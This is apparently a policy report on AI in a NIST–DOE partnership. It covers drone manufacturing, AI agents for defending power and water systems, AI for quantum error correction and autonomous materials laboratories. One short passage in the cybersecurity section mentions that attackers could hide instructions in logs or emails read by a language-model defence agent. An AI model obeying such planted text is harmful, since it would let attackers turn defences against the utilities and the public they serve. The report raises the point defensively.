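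Demand is the other constraint, although it is growing quickly. There seems to be no official count of American drone production, so military purchases are the best available guide to the market. In late 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million over the next two to three years.

In February 2026, the Pentagon's $1 billion Drone Dominance programme named 25 companies to compete for about $150 million in first orders, and the military planned to field 30,000 small drones during the year. If those two figures refer to the same aircraft, the average price is $5,000. Under the original plan, orders would reach 150,000 drones in the final phase, at about $2,300 each. Manufacturers would have to supply five times as many drones at less than half the price, so they have a strong reason to look for cheaper ways of working.

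A tenfold increase could therefore find buyers if the military keeps to its plans. But 25 companies competed for the first round, and those that lose have little reason to expand. Civilian demand is harder to predict. American companies have struggled to match the prices of Chinese drones, though federal restrictions on new foreign models since December 2025 should help them.

NIST's project is also one of several efforts to solve the same problem. In July 2026 Carnegie Mellon University announced an initiative with several American drone manufacturers and the company builder Carnegie Foundry. It draws on more than $50 million that the university has invested in robotics, manufacturing and commercialisation, over twice the total award for NIST's two centres. The initiative has no stated connection to NIST.

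Spreading any successful methods may be harder than developing them. NIST usually reaches small manufacturers through the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of advisers that cost $175 million in fiscal 2026. The administration proposed eliminating its federal funding in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that a House bill would keep funding at the 2026 level. Without the network, MITRE and NIST would need another way to reach the small companies that make many drone parts.

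### The planned AI manufacturing institute

NIST has been planning a larger manufacturing project, the AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute, since before the two centres existed. The institute would join Manufacturing USA, a network of 17 institutes in which companies, universities and government agencies share the cost of developing new production methods. The Defense Department sponsors nine of them, DOE seven and the Commerce Department one.

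NIST would provide up to $70 million over five years, and the institute would have to raise at least as much from nonfederal sources. At full funding, the institute would have at least $140 million, seven times the award for the two centres. The institute's award is separate and has an open competition, and NIST has not said that it is part of the Genesis Mission.

NIST also expects the institute to predict supply chain disruptions and reduce their effects, a problem the drone project mostly does not address. A model that predicted a battery shortage three months ahead could give a drone company time to find another supplier, if one existed. NIST expects the institute to optimise production and predict when machines will need maintenance as well.

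The institute is well behind its original schedule. NIST at first hoped to open the competition in early spring 2024. NIST (2024) opened it later that year, with initial proposals due by 30 September. In December 2025 the agency said it would announce the winner "in the coming months", but in June 2026 its budget officials still described the institute as "expected". More than two years after the first deadline, NIST does not appear to have named a winner.

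### How AI agents could defend infrastructure

NIST wants the cybersecurity centre to develop agents for "ultra-high-speed cyberthreat detection and remediation" in power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and healthcare. MITRE's description also includes predicting failures and analysing large amounts of data for new risks. In practice the agents would mainly stop intruders and fix the software flaws that let them in.

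Suppose an attacker steals an engineer's password and logs in to a water utility's network at three in the morning. Ordinary security software may flag the unusual time. An agent could then investigate as a human analyst would, checking whether the engineer was on call, what else the account had done that night and whether those actions matched a known method of attack. If they did, the agent could propose locking the account and disconnecting the computer, after checking that no essential equipment depended on it. After acting, it would watch for further activity and reverse the changes if the alarm was false.

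A trained analyst can do all of this, but it may take hours, and many small utilities have nobody on duty at night. Attackers can also use AI to work faster, so defenders' response time matters more than it used to.

Repairing a flaw takes longer. The process usually has five steps:

1. The agent searches the program for mistakes by reading the code and feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. It might notice that a pump controller's software accepts messages of any length but has room for only 256 characters.
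2. It proves that the flaw is real by creating a message that crashes a copy of the program. This eliminates many false alarms.
3. It traces the crash to its cause and writes a repair, such as a check that rejects messages that are too long.
4. It rebuilds the program, sends the harmful message again and runs the program's normal tests to make sure that everything else still works.
5. The utility, the software's developer or the agent itself installs the repaired version on the real equipment.

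The first four steps can happen on an isolated computer, where a mistake does little harm, but the fifth changes a system that people depend on.

#### The evidence so far

The strongest controlled test of the first four steps is the AI Cyber Challenge, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs totalling about 54 million lines of code.

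Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters, and patched 43 of them. In the semifinal a year earlier, the entrants had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152, much less than a security specialist would charge for several days of work.

These figures combine the results of all seven teams, so no single system did as well. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. But the competition took place more than a year ago and AI models have improved greatly since, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

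In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly severe. In April, Mozilla released a version of the browser that fixed 271 flaws found by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. When flaws are found at that rate, security depends on how quickly people can review and install the repairs, which is a good reason for NIST to include remediation in the centre's goal.

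The evidence is weaker for the systems that NIST wants to protect. Firefox and the programs in DARPA's competition have public source code and extensive automated tests, and developers can easily run a spare copy. The software in a substation or water plant often belongs to a vendor that does not share its code, and it may run on decades-old equipment. Neither Mozilla's experience nor the competition involved installing a repair on industrial machinery while it was running. Both also involved repairing software, which is a different task from detecting an intruder.

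#### Why automatic repair is risky

An office computer can usually restart without much harm, but a controller that runs a pump or a circuit breaker may have to work continuously for months, and restarting it at the wrong moment can cause the outage that the defenders are trying to prevent.

A small change can have effects far from where someone makes it. In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated the software on one computer on the plant's business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The safety systems responded to the missing data as they would to a drop in the water that cools the reactor's fuel, and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. Nobody had attacked the plant, and the safety systems worked as designed.

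Speed can also spread an error. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. An AI agent that installed one faulty repair at hundreds of utilities could cause similar damage before anyone noticed.

Attackers could also exploit automatic defences. If an agent always disconnects equipment that shows signs of an intrusion, an attacker can cause an outage by faking those signs. If the agent is built on a language model, an attacker can also hide instructions in the text it reads, such as a log entry or an email. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers attacks of this kind, so the centre has a starting point for testing against them.

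A sensible design would give the agent different powers for different actions. It could lock a suspicious email account immediately, since the account is easy to unlock. It could also prepare a repair for a pump controller and test it, ideally on a digital twin or spare hardware, but it would wait for an operator to approve the installation during planned maintenance. Waiting for approval would slow the response, and a fast attacker might do serious damage in the meantime.

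NIST has not said how much the AI could do without human supervision. It used the phrase "human in the loop" for the manufacturing centre's robots but not for the cybersecurity agents, whose unsupervised mistakes could affect far more people. The omission may only reflect the brevity of a press release.

The people who operate the equipment would have to make many of these decisions. Gary Barlet of the cybersecurity company Illumio told CyberScoop that technologists too often build such centres for other technologists and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. He wanted power and water to be among the centre's first priorities because most other essential services depend on them.

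Small utilities may be the hardest to help, because an agent that needs a specialist to supervise it would be of little use to a town without one. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve small towns. At the March 2026 meeting of NIST's advisers, April Subashe, who works in technology support for the city of St. George, Utah, described a gap between NIST's technical guidance and what local governments can manage. Subashe suggested working directly with these governments to find out whether NIST's standards are usable where money and staff are short.

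## How could AI help the two agencies' work in quantum science?

AI could help NIST and the DOE Office of Science most by reducing the errors that quantum devices make, which are the field's main practical problem. Experiments in 2025 showed that AI can retune a quantum processor while it runs and identify errors quickly and accurately. Even so, DOE's goal of a fault-tolerant quantum computer in 2028 looks optimistic. Both agencies have large quantum programmes, and quantum science is one of the three fields in their agreement, but they have announced no specific joint quantum project.

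### Qubits, noise and error correction

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses *qubits*, physical systems with two states, such as a charged atom with two energy levels. A qubit can be in a combination of both states. Several qubits can also be *entangled*, which means that describing each one separately leaves out some information about the group.

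A full description of 50 entangled qubits takes 2^50 numbers, or about a million billion. The electrons in a molecule follow the same rules, so ordinary computers struggle to simulate large molecules exactly, and chemists hope that quantum computers will do better. But a quantum computer cannot print out all those numbers, because measuring a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys its combination of the two. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers tend to cancel out before the measurement.

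Heat, stray magnetic fields and imperfect control pulses disturb qubits. On good machines, an operation on two qubits fails once in every 1,000 to 10,000 tries. Useful calculations in chemistry may need millions or billions of operations.

Error correction deals with this by spreading the information in one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits agree, without measuring the information itself.

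Suppose three qubits should all agree, and each has a 1% chance of flipping. One check compares qubits 1 and 2, and another compares qubits 2 and 3. If only the first check fails, either qubit 1 flipped or qubits 2 and 3 both did. A single flip is about 99 times as likely, so the best response is to correct qubit 1, although this will occasionally be wrong. The software that makes this choice is called a *decoder*. Real codes must also handle faulty checks and a kind of error that ordinary bits do not have. A *fault-tolerant* machine can keep errors under control throughout a long calculation, despite faults in the correction process itself.

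### How much a small improvement is worth

The best-known code, the surface code, arranges qubits in a square grid. Its *distance*, d, is the width of the grid. One logical qubit needs d² qubits to hold the data and d² − 1 to run the checks, so a distance-7 code uses 97 physical qubits.

The logical error rate is roughly

p_L ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, A is a constant, and p_th is the *threshold*, which is often around 1%. If p is above the threshold, a larger grid makes the logical qubit worse, because it adds errors faster than the code can remove them. Below the threshold, a larger grid helps.

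The exponent is the smallest number of physical errors that can make the decoder fail if they fall in the wrong places, which is four at distance 7. The chance of four independent errors is proportional to p⁴, so halving p cuts the logical error rate by a factor of 2⁴, or 16.

AI can affect two terms in the formula. Better calibration lowers p. A better decoder misidentifies fewer errors from the same checks, which mostly acts like a higher p_th. The table shows the effect at distance 7, starting from a physical error rate of 0.5% and a threshold of 1%.

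| Change | p / p_th | Logical error rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100% |
| Calibration lowers p by a tenth | 0.45 | 66% |
| A better decoder raises p_th by a tenth | 0.45 | 68% |
| Both of these | 0.41 | 45% |
| Calibration halves p | 0.25 | 6% |

Together, the two modest improvements remove more than half of the logical errors, and the benefit grows with the size of the code. At distance 15, the better decoder alone would remove more than half of them.

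Lower error rates also reduce the number of physical qubits needed. Suppose a calculation can tolerate one logical error in 100 million steps, and A is 0.1. With p at half the threshold, each logical qubit needs a distance of 47, which takes 4,417 physical qubits. With p at a quarter of the threshold, it needs a distance of only 23, which takes 1,057. A machine with 200 logical qubits would therefore need about 210,000 physical qubits instead of 880,000.

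The formula is approximate because it assumes that errors are independent, while a cosmic ray can disturb many qubits at once. Newer codes can need far fewer qubits. One that IBM researchers published in 2024 stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, though it requires connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build.

### Calibration and control

Every qubit has settings, such as the frequency, strength and length of the pulses that control it. The best values drift over hours or even minutes, and operators normally stop the machine to find them again, which will not work for a calculation that has to run for days.

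In November 2025, researchers at Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind reported a way to recalibrate a quantum computer during a calculation. They gave the constant stream of failed checks that error correction already produces to a reinforcement learning agent, software that learns by trial and error from a score. The agent made small changes to the control settings and kept those that led to fewer failed checks.

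The researchers then deliberately made the settings of a superconducting processor drift. With the agent running, the logical error rate was 3.5 times as stable. The agent also improved on the best results from conventional calibration and expert tuning. In simulations of codes up to distance 15, it learned equally fast regardless of code size, which matters because a person cannot tune hundreds of thousands of qubits by hand.

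AI can also help set up a quantum computer. Some quantum computers hold each atom in a focused beam of light, and they have to move atoms to fill gaps in the array before a calculation starts. In 2025 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China used an AI model to calculate the light patterns for moving all the atoms at once. The team arranged up to 2,024 atoms in 60 milliseconds, and the time did not increase with the number of atoms. Calculating with the atoms is much harder than arranging them.

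The Mission's challenge on quantum systems covers this kind of work. The Department of Energy calls for AI that can adapt to drift in real time and learn to control a device "when observation is costly and destructive". Google's method partly avoids that difficulty because it uses measurements that error correction has to make anyway.

### Decoding errors

A decoder has to be fast as well as accurate. A superconducting processor runs a round of checks about every microsecond. If the decoder takes two microseconds per round, it will be a second behind after one second of calculation, and the delay will keep growing.

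Early neural-network decoders were accurate but too slow. In December 2025, Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI reported that AlphaQubit 2 could decode the surface code up to distance 11 in less than a microsecond per round on commercially available AI chips. It was also more accurate than the leading real-time decoders. This removed the main practical objection to neural decoders for codes up to that size, but the 2028 machine may need larger codes and will have to decode many logical qubits together.

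Harvard physicist Mikhail Lukin and colleagues tested a machine-learning decoder on a quantum computer that used up to 448 atoms held by light. In results published in 2025, the error rate was about half the threshold, so adding qubits reduced errors. The decoder was only part of the reason, since the team could also detect when an atom had escaped. Each round of error correction takes roughly a thousand times as long on these machines as on superconducting ones, which gives a decoder much more time.

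Lukin now leads a $12 million project under the Genesis Mission to continue this research. Sweet (2026) reports in *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* that the team will train AI models to learn which errors matter most for particular problems in materials science, chemistry and nuclear science. The team will then use AI to design codes and decoders for those problems, which it will test on machines at Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Many errors barely affect the final answer, so a code that ignored them could use fewer qubits. The partners include three DOE laboratories, NVIDIA and Anthropic, but not NIST.

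A smaller set of Mission grants has a similar aim. The software company BlueQubit and its partners received $1.5 million to reduce decoding delays and the number of physical qubits needed, according to Intelligence Community News' *BlueQubit and partners secure Genesis Mission grants*. The participants include Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, Microsoft and several universities.

### Designing algorithms and circuits

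A quantum program is a sequence of operations, called a *circuit*. In most error-correcting codes, some operations take far more qubits or time than others. The usual example is the T gate, which can require a separate group of qubits to prepare it. A circuit with half as many T gates may therefore run much faster or on a smaller machine.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind and the quantum company Quantinuum published results from AlphaTensor-Quantum, an AI system they built to remove T gates from quantum circuits. The system converts a circuit into a three-dimensional table of numbers and plays a game in which each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table. The moves that reduce the table to zero correspond to a new circuit, and fewer moves mean fewer T gates.

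The system matched or beat earlier methods on a set of arithmetic circuits. For one type of multiplication, it found a method similar to Karatsuba's algorithm, a shortcut discovered in 1960. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 small multiplications, while Karatsuba's method takes 27, and the saving grows as the numbers get longer. It also reproduced the best human designs for parts of some quantum chemistry calculations.

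This is valuable, but it only reduces the computing resources that known algorithms need. One aim of the Mission's challenge on quantum algorithms is to find new ones with a "provable quantum advantage", meaning a proof that they beat any ordinary computer. Another is to develop AI that would turn a scientist's plain description of a problem into a working circuit. AI has become much better at mathematics and programming since early 2025, so both aims are more realistic now. A new algorithm also needs no new hardware, and other researchers can check a proof without a quantum computer.

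### Sensors and networks

The sensitivity that makes qubits unreliable also makes them good sensors. An atom whose energy levels shift in a magnetic field can measure that field very precisely. It is hard, though, to separate the field's effect from everything else that affects the atom.

In April 2025 the Australian company Q-CTRL reported a test of quantum magnetometers for navigation without GPS. Rocks in the Earth's crust cause small variations in the magnetic field, and an aircraft can find its position by comparing its readings with a map. The aircraft also has its own magnetic field, which Q-CTRL's software learned to recognise and remove from the readings during the flight, without special manoeuvres. In every airborne trial, the final position was at least 11 times as accurate as that of a high-grade inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the aircraft's own motion.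 The best result was 46 times as accurate, and the smallest error was 22 metres.

The software in this test only processed the readings. Under the Mission's challenge, AI would also improve the entanglement between sensors and control networks of them. In principle, entangled sensors can be more precise than the same number working separately, but entanglement is fragile, so this benefit is harder to achieve outside the laboratory.

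Quantum communication sends entangled particles of light, usually through optical fibre. Temperature changes and vibration alter the light on the way, and the network has to compensate. In its challenge, DOE proposes using AI to design and control networks with many nodes. Simpler methods may be enough for a single link. Researchers at Oak Ridge used automatic feedback to keep a quantum signal stable for more than 30 hours on a commercial fibre network in Chattanooga. AI would be more useful for choosing routes and prioritising repairs in a large network.

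### What each agency could bring

NIST has worked on quantum devices for decades because the most precise measurements depend on them. David Wineland of NIST shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics for methods of controlling single ions (charged atoms). Many quantum computers now use these methods. In 2025 NIST reported that its aluminium-ion clock was accurate to about 5.5 parts in 10^19, an error of less than a second over the age of the universe. The agency also makes some of the best detectors for single particles of light.

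NIST's skill in measuring how well quantum devices perform may matter most for AI, because an AI controller improves whatever score it receives, and a misleading score would train it to do the wrong thing. In 2008 NIST physicists demonstrated a version of randomised benchmarking, a now-standard test that runs long random sequences of operations to find the average error. Justyna Zwolak and colleagues at NIST have also developed machine learning to tune quantum dots, which are tiny traps for single electrons, and have published data for testing such software.

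NIST also supports industry. The government's *Agency Announcements* on quantum science describe an agreement under which the nonprofit SRI International is setting up a centre to speed the manufacture of quantum components.

DOE's programme is much larger. In November 2025 the department committed $625 million to renew its five quantum research centres, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $625 Million to Advance the Next Phase* (2025). Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge each lead one. The centres have improved the materials in qubits and developed new algorithms. The Brookhaven centre will receive $125 million over five years to develop better materials and fault-tolerant machines made of connected modules, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *DOE Renews Brookhaven Lab-led Quantum Research Center*.

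The next table pairs the agencies' strengths for each task. The pairings are inferred from what each agency has, and neither has announced them as plans.

| Task | NIST | DOE |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and control | Tests of error rates; software for tuning quantum dots | X-ray sources and microscopes that can reveal defects in qubit materials |
| Decoding | Ion-trap experiments that produce real error data | Supercomputers to simulate errors for training |
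| Algorithms and circuits | Theorists at joint institutes with the University of Maryland | Scientific problems to solve, and supercomputers to check small cases |
| Sensors and networks | Atomic clocks and single-photon detectors | Particle physics experiments and links between laboratories |

Decoding is perhaps the easiest place to start. A neural decoder needs a very large number of examples, most of which must come from simulation, and then a smaller number from a real device to learn that device's peculiarities. DOE could produce the simulations and NIST could produce the measurements, and the agencies would mainly have to exchange data.

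The agencies' scientists have worked together before. In 2007 a team from NIST and Los Alamos, a DOE weapons laboratory, used NIST's detectors to send secret encryption keys through 107 kilometres of optical fibre. NIST was also an original partner in Fermilab's quantum centre, whose researchers, including one from NIST, found that the natural oxide on niobium was shortening the life of superconducting qubits. Covering the niobium with another material let the qubits keep their state two to five times as long, and with a tantalum coating the typical lifetime was over 300 microseconds.

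None of this required the new memorandum, and neither result depended on AI. But the niobium study is a good model for joint work because it lowered the physical error rate at its source, which helps every decoder and algorithm. Fermilab now leads a Genesis Mission award in quantum information science (Fermilab, 2026), and the partnership could naturally continue there.

### The 2028 goal

In March 2026, DOE's Darío Gil said the Mission's goals included quantum computers "that aren't error prone by 2028", as paraphrased in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*. That wording is a little misleading. The physical qubits in a fault-tolerant computer still make errors constantly, but the computer corrects enough of them to finish the calculation.

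In May DOE asked companies and researchers for information about building such a machine, according to Quantum Computing Report. It wanted 150 to 250 logical qubits by 2028 (Washington Technology, *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer*, 2026). On 23 June DOE launched an initiative called Quantum Genesis, with a competition for companies, a user facility with several types of quantum computer, and research on applications. The launch announcement, *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026), put the number of logical qubits in the "low hundreds".

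The competition opened in September, offering up to $215 million to American companies that reach its milestones (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). By then the target was at least 100 logical qubits, according to Ivezic (2026, *DOE $215M Q Competition*). That is below the range DOE gave in May, so the target may have become somewhat easier.

DOE chose the date itself. Trump's executive order on quantum technology, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (White House, 2026), calls for at least one computer capable of scientific discovery at a DOE facility but sets no deadline.

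There are good reasons to doubt DOE's 2028 date. In June 2025, IBM said it expected to deliver a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029, a year later. In November 2025, Quantinuum reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical ones. That is an impressive number, but only about two physical qubits per logical qubit gives too little protection against errors for very long calculations.

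DARPA has a later target and is testing whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. In October 2026 it moved Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq to the final stage, according to *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two dates do not contradict each other, because DARPA has a higher standard and requires the results to be worth more than the machine costs to run. Atom Computing says DARPA's final stage brings up to $300 million, which is more than DOE's whole competition. DOE is probably relying on companies to pay for most of the development.

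It is also unclear what would count as success. *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that DOE has named eight scientific problems for judging the machines but no public benchmarks. The number of logical qubits alone is a poor measure of usefulness. According to a 2021 estimate, simulating the part of an enzyme that bacteria use to make fertiliser from air would take about 2,000 logical qubits and billions of computationally demanding operations. Better algorithms have since reduced such estimates, and AI could reduce them further, but a machine with 100 logical qubits would need easier problems.

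The best argument for the early date is that AI can improve calibration, decoding and algorithms at the same time, and the gains multiply. But companies still have to manufacture the chips, lasers and refrigerators and get them to work together, which takes time even with a perfect design. A demonstration of 100 logical qubits in 2028 seems possible, but a machine that regularly produces scientific results beyond the reach of supercomputers seems unlikely by then.

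NIST has no stated role in Quantum Genesis, though the order gives several to its parent, the Commerce Department. Commerce is to make its expertise available for the new computer and plan how to encourage companies to contribute. It must also write a five-year plan for commercial quantum sensors and more precise timing over quantum networks, while DOE plans for scientific sensing and networks that connect quantum computers. NIST's clocks and detectors would be useful for both plans.

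NIST's clearest opportunity is a new national centre for measuring how well quantum computers perform, which DOE must establish by 19 December 2026 in consultation with the Commerce and War departments. Independent tests could supply the benchmarks that the 2028 goal lacks, and NIST has been developing such tests for almost two decades. The order requires DOE only to consult, so NIST might design the tests or only comment on DOE's plans.

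## How could AI help in materials and biotechnology?

AI could help the two agencies find useful materials with far fewer experiments. In 2020 a team from NIST, a DOE laboratory and several universities reported finding a better memory material after measuring only about a tenth of its samples. AI has been less reliable at predicting which materials can exist, and chemists dispute whether compounds made by robots at another DOE laboratory were new. In both materials and biotechnology, AI can now produce predictions much faster than anyone can check them, and checking them depends on good measurements, which are NIST's speciality.

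### How an autonomous laboratory chooses experiments

An autonomous laboratory repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model predicts a property, such as hardness, for every candidate material and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
2. A rule uses both numbers to choose the next experiment.
3. A robot or computer-controlled instrument carries out the experiment.
4. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

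This method is called *Bayesian optimisation*. Researchers have used such closed loops to make carbon nanotubes, coat thin films and improve battery protocols, according to *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026).

The model is often a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar compositions have similar properties. Its predictions are fairly certain close to alloys that the laboratory has already measured and uncertain far from them. A common rule gives each candidate x the score

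μ(x) + βσ(x)

where μ is the predicted value, σ is the uncertainty, and β sets how strongly the search favours the unknown. The table shows three made-up alloys with β set to 2.

| Alloy | Predicted hardness | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, similar to the best alloy so far | 10.0 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| B, unlike anything measured so far | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| C, similar to several soft alloys | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.8 |

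The laboratory measures B next, although A has the higher predicted hardness. If B is soft, the model lowers its predictions for similar alloys and the search probably returns to A. If B is very hard, the search moves to alloys like B.

The time savings can be large. If the proportions of three elements change in steps of 1%, there are 5,151 possible compositions, including those that leave out one or two of the elements. Measuring all of them at half an hour each would take about 107 days without a break. A loop that needed only a tenth of the measurements would finish in about 11 days. With a fourth element there are 176,851 compositions, which would take about ten years to measure, and even a tenth of them would take about a year.

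The share of compositions that an AI-guided experimental loop needs to measure depends on the material. When a property changes gradually, neighbouring compositions have almost the same value, so the loop can skip most of them. It may miss a property that appears only in a narrow range of compositions. Choosing measurements well saves little time if making each sample takes much longer than measuring it.

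### CAMEO, a NIST experiment at a DOE X-ray source

The closest precedent for the agreement is CAMEO, a system that chose and ran X-ray experiments at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, one of the Office of Science's ten laboratories. Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning*, used it to look for a better phase-change memory material. These materials store data by switching between a crystalline state and a glassy one, which absorb light differently. Some rewritable DVDs use GST225, a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium. The team wanted a mixture of the same three elements with a greater optical difference between the two states.

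The researchers first prepared a wafer with 177 compositions and recorded how each reflected light. CAMEO then ran the X-ray equipment. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so the pattern shows which crystal structure, or *phase*, a sample has.

CAMEO began by choosing the samples that would reveal most about which phases form at which compositions. Once its map of the phases was 80% settled, it switched to looking for the best material in the most promising region. Its score for each sample was

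μ(x) + βσ(x) + γd(x)

The first two terms are the same as before. The third contains d(x), the distance to the nearest boundary between phases, and researchers can set γ to steer the search towards or away from these boundaries. CAMEO also fitted a separate model to each phase region, because properties can change abruptly between phases and a single smooth model would blur the change.

CAMEO found the best material, Ge₄Sb₆Te₇, in its 19th cycle, after about ten hours. Measuring all 177 samples would have taken more than 90 hours. The material's *bandgap*, which determines the colours of light it absorbs, differed between the two states by 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for GST225. Test devices made from it survived at least 30,000 switching cycles and could hold up to 50% more distinct levels of data. The material lies on a phase boundary, which supports the decision to map the phases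 first.

The system was not fully autonomous, because a human expert had to calculate the bandgap difference from the optical data in each cycle while the X-ray measurement ran. A cycle took 20 to 25 minutes, and an X-ray measurement at SLAC typically takes about 30 seconds, so the human calculation was probably the slowest step. CAMEO only chose which finished sample to examine next. A laboratory that also has to make each sample needs more robots, and more can go wrong.

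Part of the saving came from the SLAC equipment, since the same measurement took more than ten minutes on the team's ordinary laboratory instrument. But controlling a DOE light source remotely was a major technical challenge. In *Closed-Loop Autonomous Experimentation Discovers Cutting-Edge Phase Change Memory Material*, the team said its long collaboration with Apurva Mehta of SLAC made a big difference. NIST scientists could therefore work this way without a memorandum, but they needed a colleague who knew the instrument well. The new agreement would be useful if it gave NIST teams without such a contact the same opportunity.

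Some of the same researchers have since improved the method. In CAMEO, knowledge of the phases improved predictions of the optical property, but the optical results did not improve the phase map. *Real-time Multi-instrument Autonomous Discovery of Novel Phase-change Memory Materials* (Lee, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each kind of measurement improves predictions of the other. The researchers put identical wafers of manganese, antimony and tellurium in two instruments, one measuring crystal structure and the other electrical resistance, and a central computer directed both.

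The system mapped the phases and found the most resistive composition in 25 cycles, which took less than five hours. The wafer has 177 positions, about seven times the number of cycles, so the team claims a seven-fold speed-up. The system searched only for high resistance in the glassy state, but a memory device needs a large difference in resistance between its two states. The materials it found are candidates that need further testing.

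### Are the new materials really new?

CAMEO searched for the best mixture of three known elements. A more ambitious use of AI is to predict new compounds and have robots make them. Researchers usually start by calculating a compound's energy with *density functional theory*, an approximate method for working out how electrons behave in a material. They predict that the compound is stable if its energy is lower than that of any mixture of other materials with the same overall composition.

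The best-known attempt is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds, out of 58 targets, in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software used X-ray patterns of the results to improve the recipes. The targets came from the laboratory's Materials Project, a large database of calculated material properties, and the team cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

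Other chemists soon disputed the result. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and most of the rest were already in the literature.

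In a *disordered* crystal, two or more elements share the same positions at random. The calculation might predict a crystal in which iron and cobalt atoms each have their own positions, while in the real material they are mixed. The difference matters because order can change a material's properties, and because the mixed version may have been known for decades.

In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. They then re-analysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 successes from 57 targets.

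The correction did not settle the dispute about novelty, because the A-Lab team counted partially disordered versions of a target as successes. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examined 35 of the A-Lab's reported successes and found that 22 had disordered relatives already known from experiments. The A-Lab showed that robots can carry out and adjust a long series of syntheses, but its results are poor evidence that robots can discover new materials.

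Success rates in later tests have varied widely, partly because researchers choose their targets differently. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) used a language model with web search to help eliminate compounds that someone had probably made before. The researchers prepared 24 samples, but eight stuck to their crucibles and could not be examined. Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together in an electric arc, but most did not form as predicted. The team also reviewed earlier tests, including one by Gautier and colleagues on a single, well-understood chemical family and one by Narayan and colleagues on sulphides and selenides.

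| Test | Compounds tested | Target formed | Not previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, as corrected by Szymanski and colleagues | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | Disputed |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8, including two in a different structure from the one predicted | 3 by the strictest count |

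The Florida team also found a promising way to choose better targets. Eleven of its 34 compounds met three conditions: a low predicted chance of disorder, a favourable energy in one of the main databases, and a structure that calculations showed would not distort spontaneously. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the researchers worked out these conditions from the same 34 results, so they still need to test them on new compounds.

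X-rays alone cannot always show whether the elements in a material are ordered. They scatter from electrons, so iron, with 26 electrons, and cobalt, with 27, look almost identical. In two of the Florida samples, the signal that would reveal whether iron and cobalt were ordered would have been at most 0.04% as strong as the main signal. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore calls for future robotic projects to confirm results with independent methods and to count attempted, reported and confirmed materials separately.

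Neutrons can distinguish iron from cobalt in a material because iron nuclei scatter them much more strongly. DOE has neutron sources at Oak Ridge, and NIST has a research reactor in Gaithersburg. A joint team could use these facilities to check the most doubtful products of DOE's robotic laboratories, though neither agency has announced such a plan.

DOE is expanding its own robotics. In October 2026 it chose four projects led by national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026). The think tank IFP notes that the companies Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI have also raised significant capital, and advises DOE to identify where it can advance the field and where to let industry lead. Independent confirmation is a sensible use of public money, since a company has little reason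 to pay for evidence that its discovery is not new.

### Why measurement standards matter

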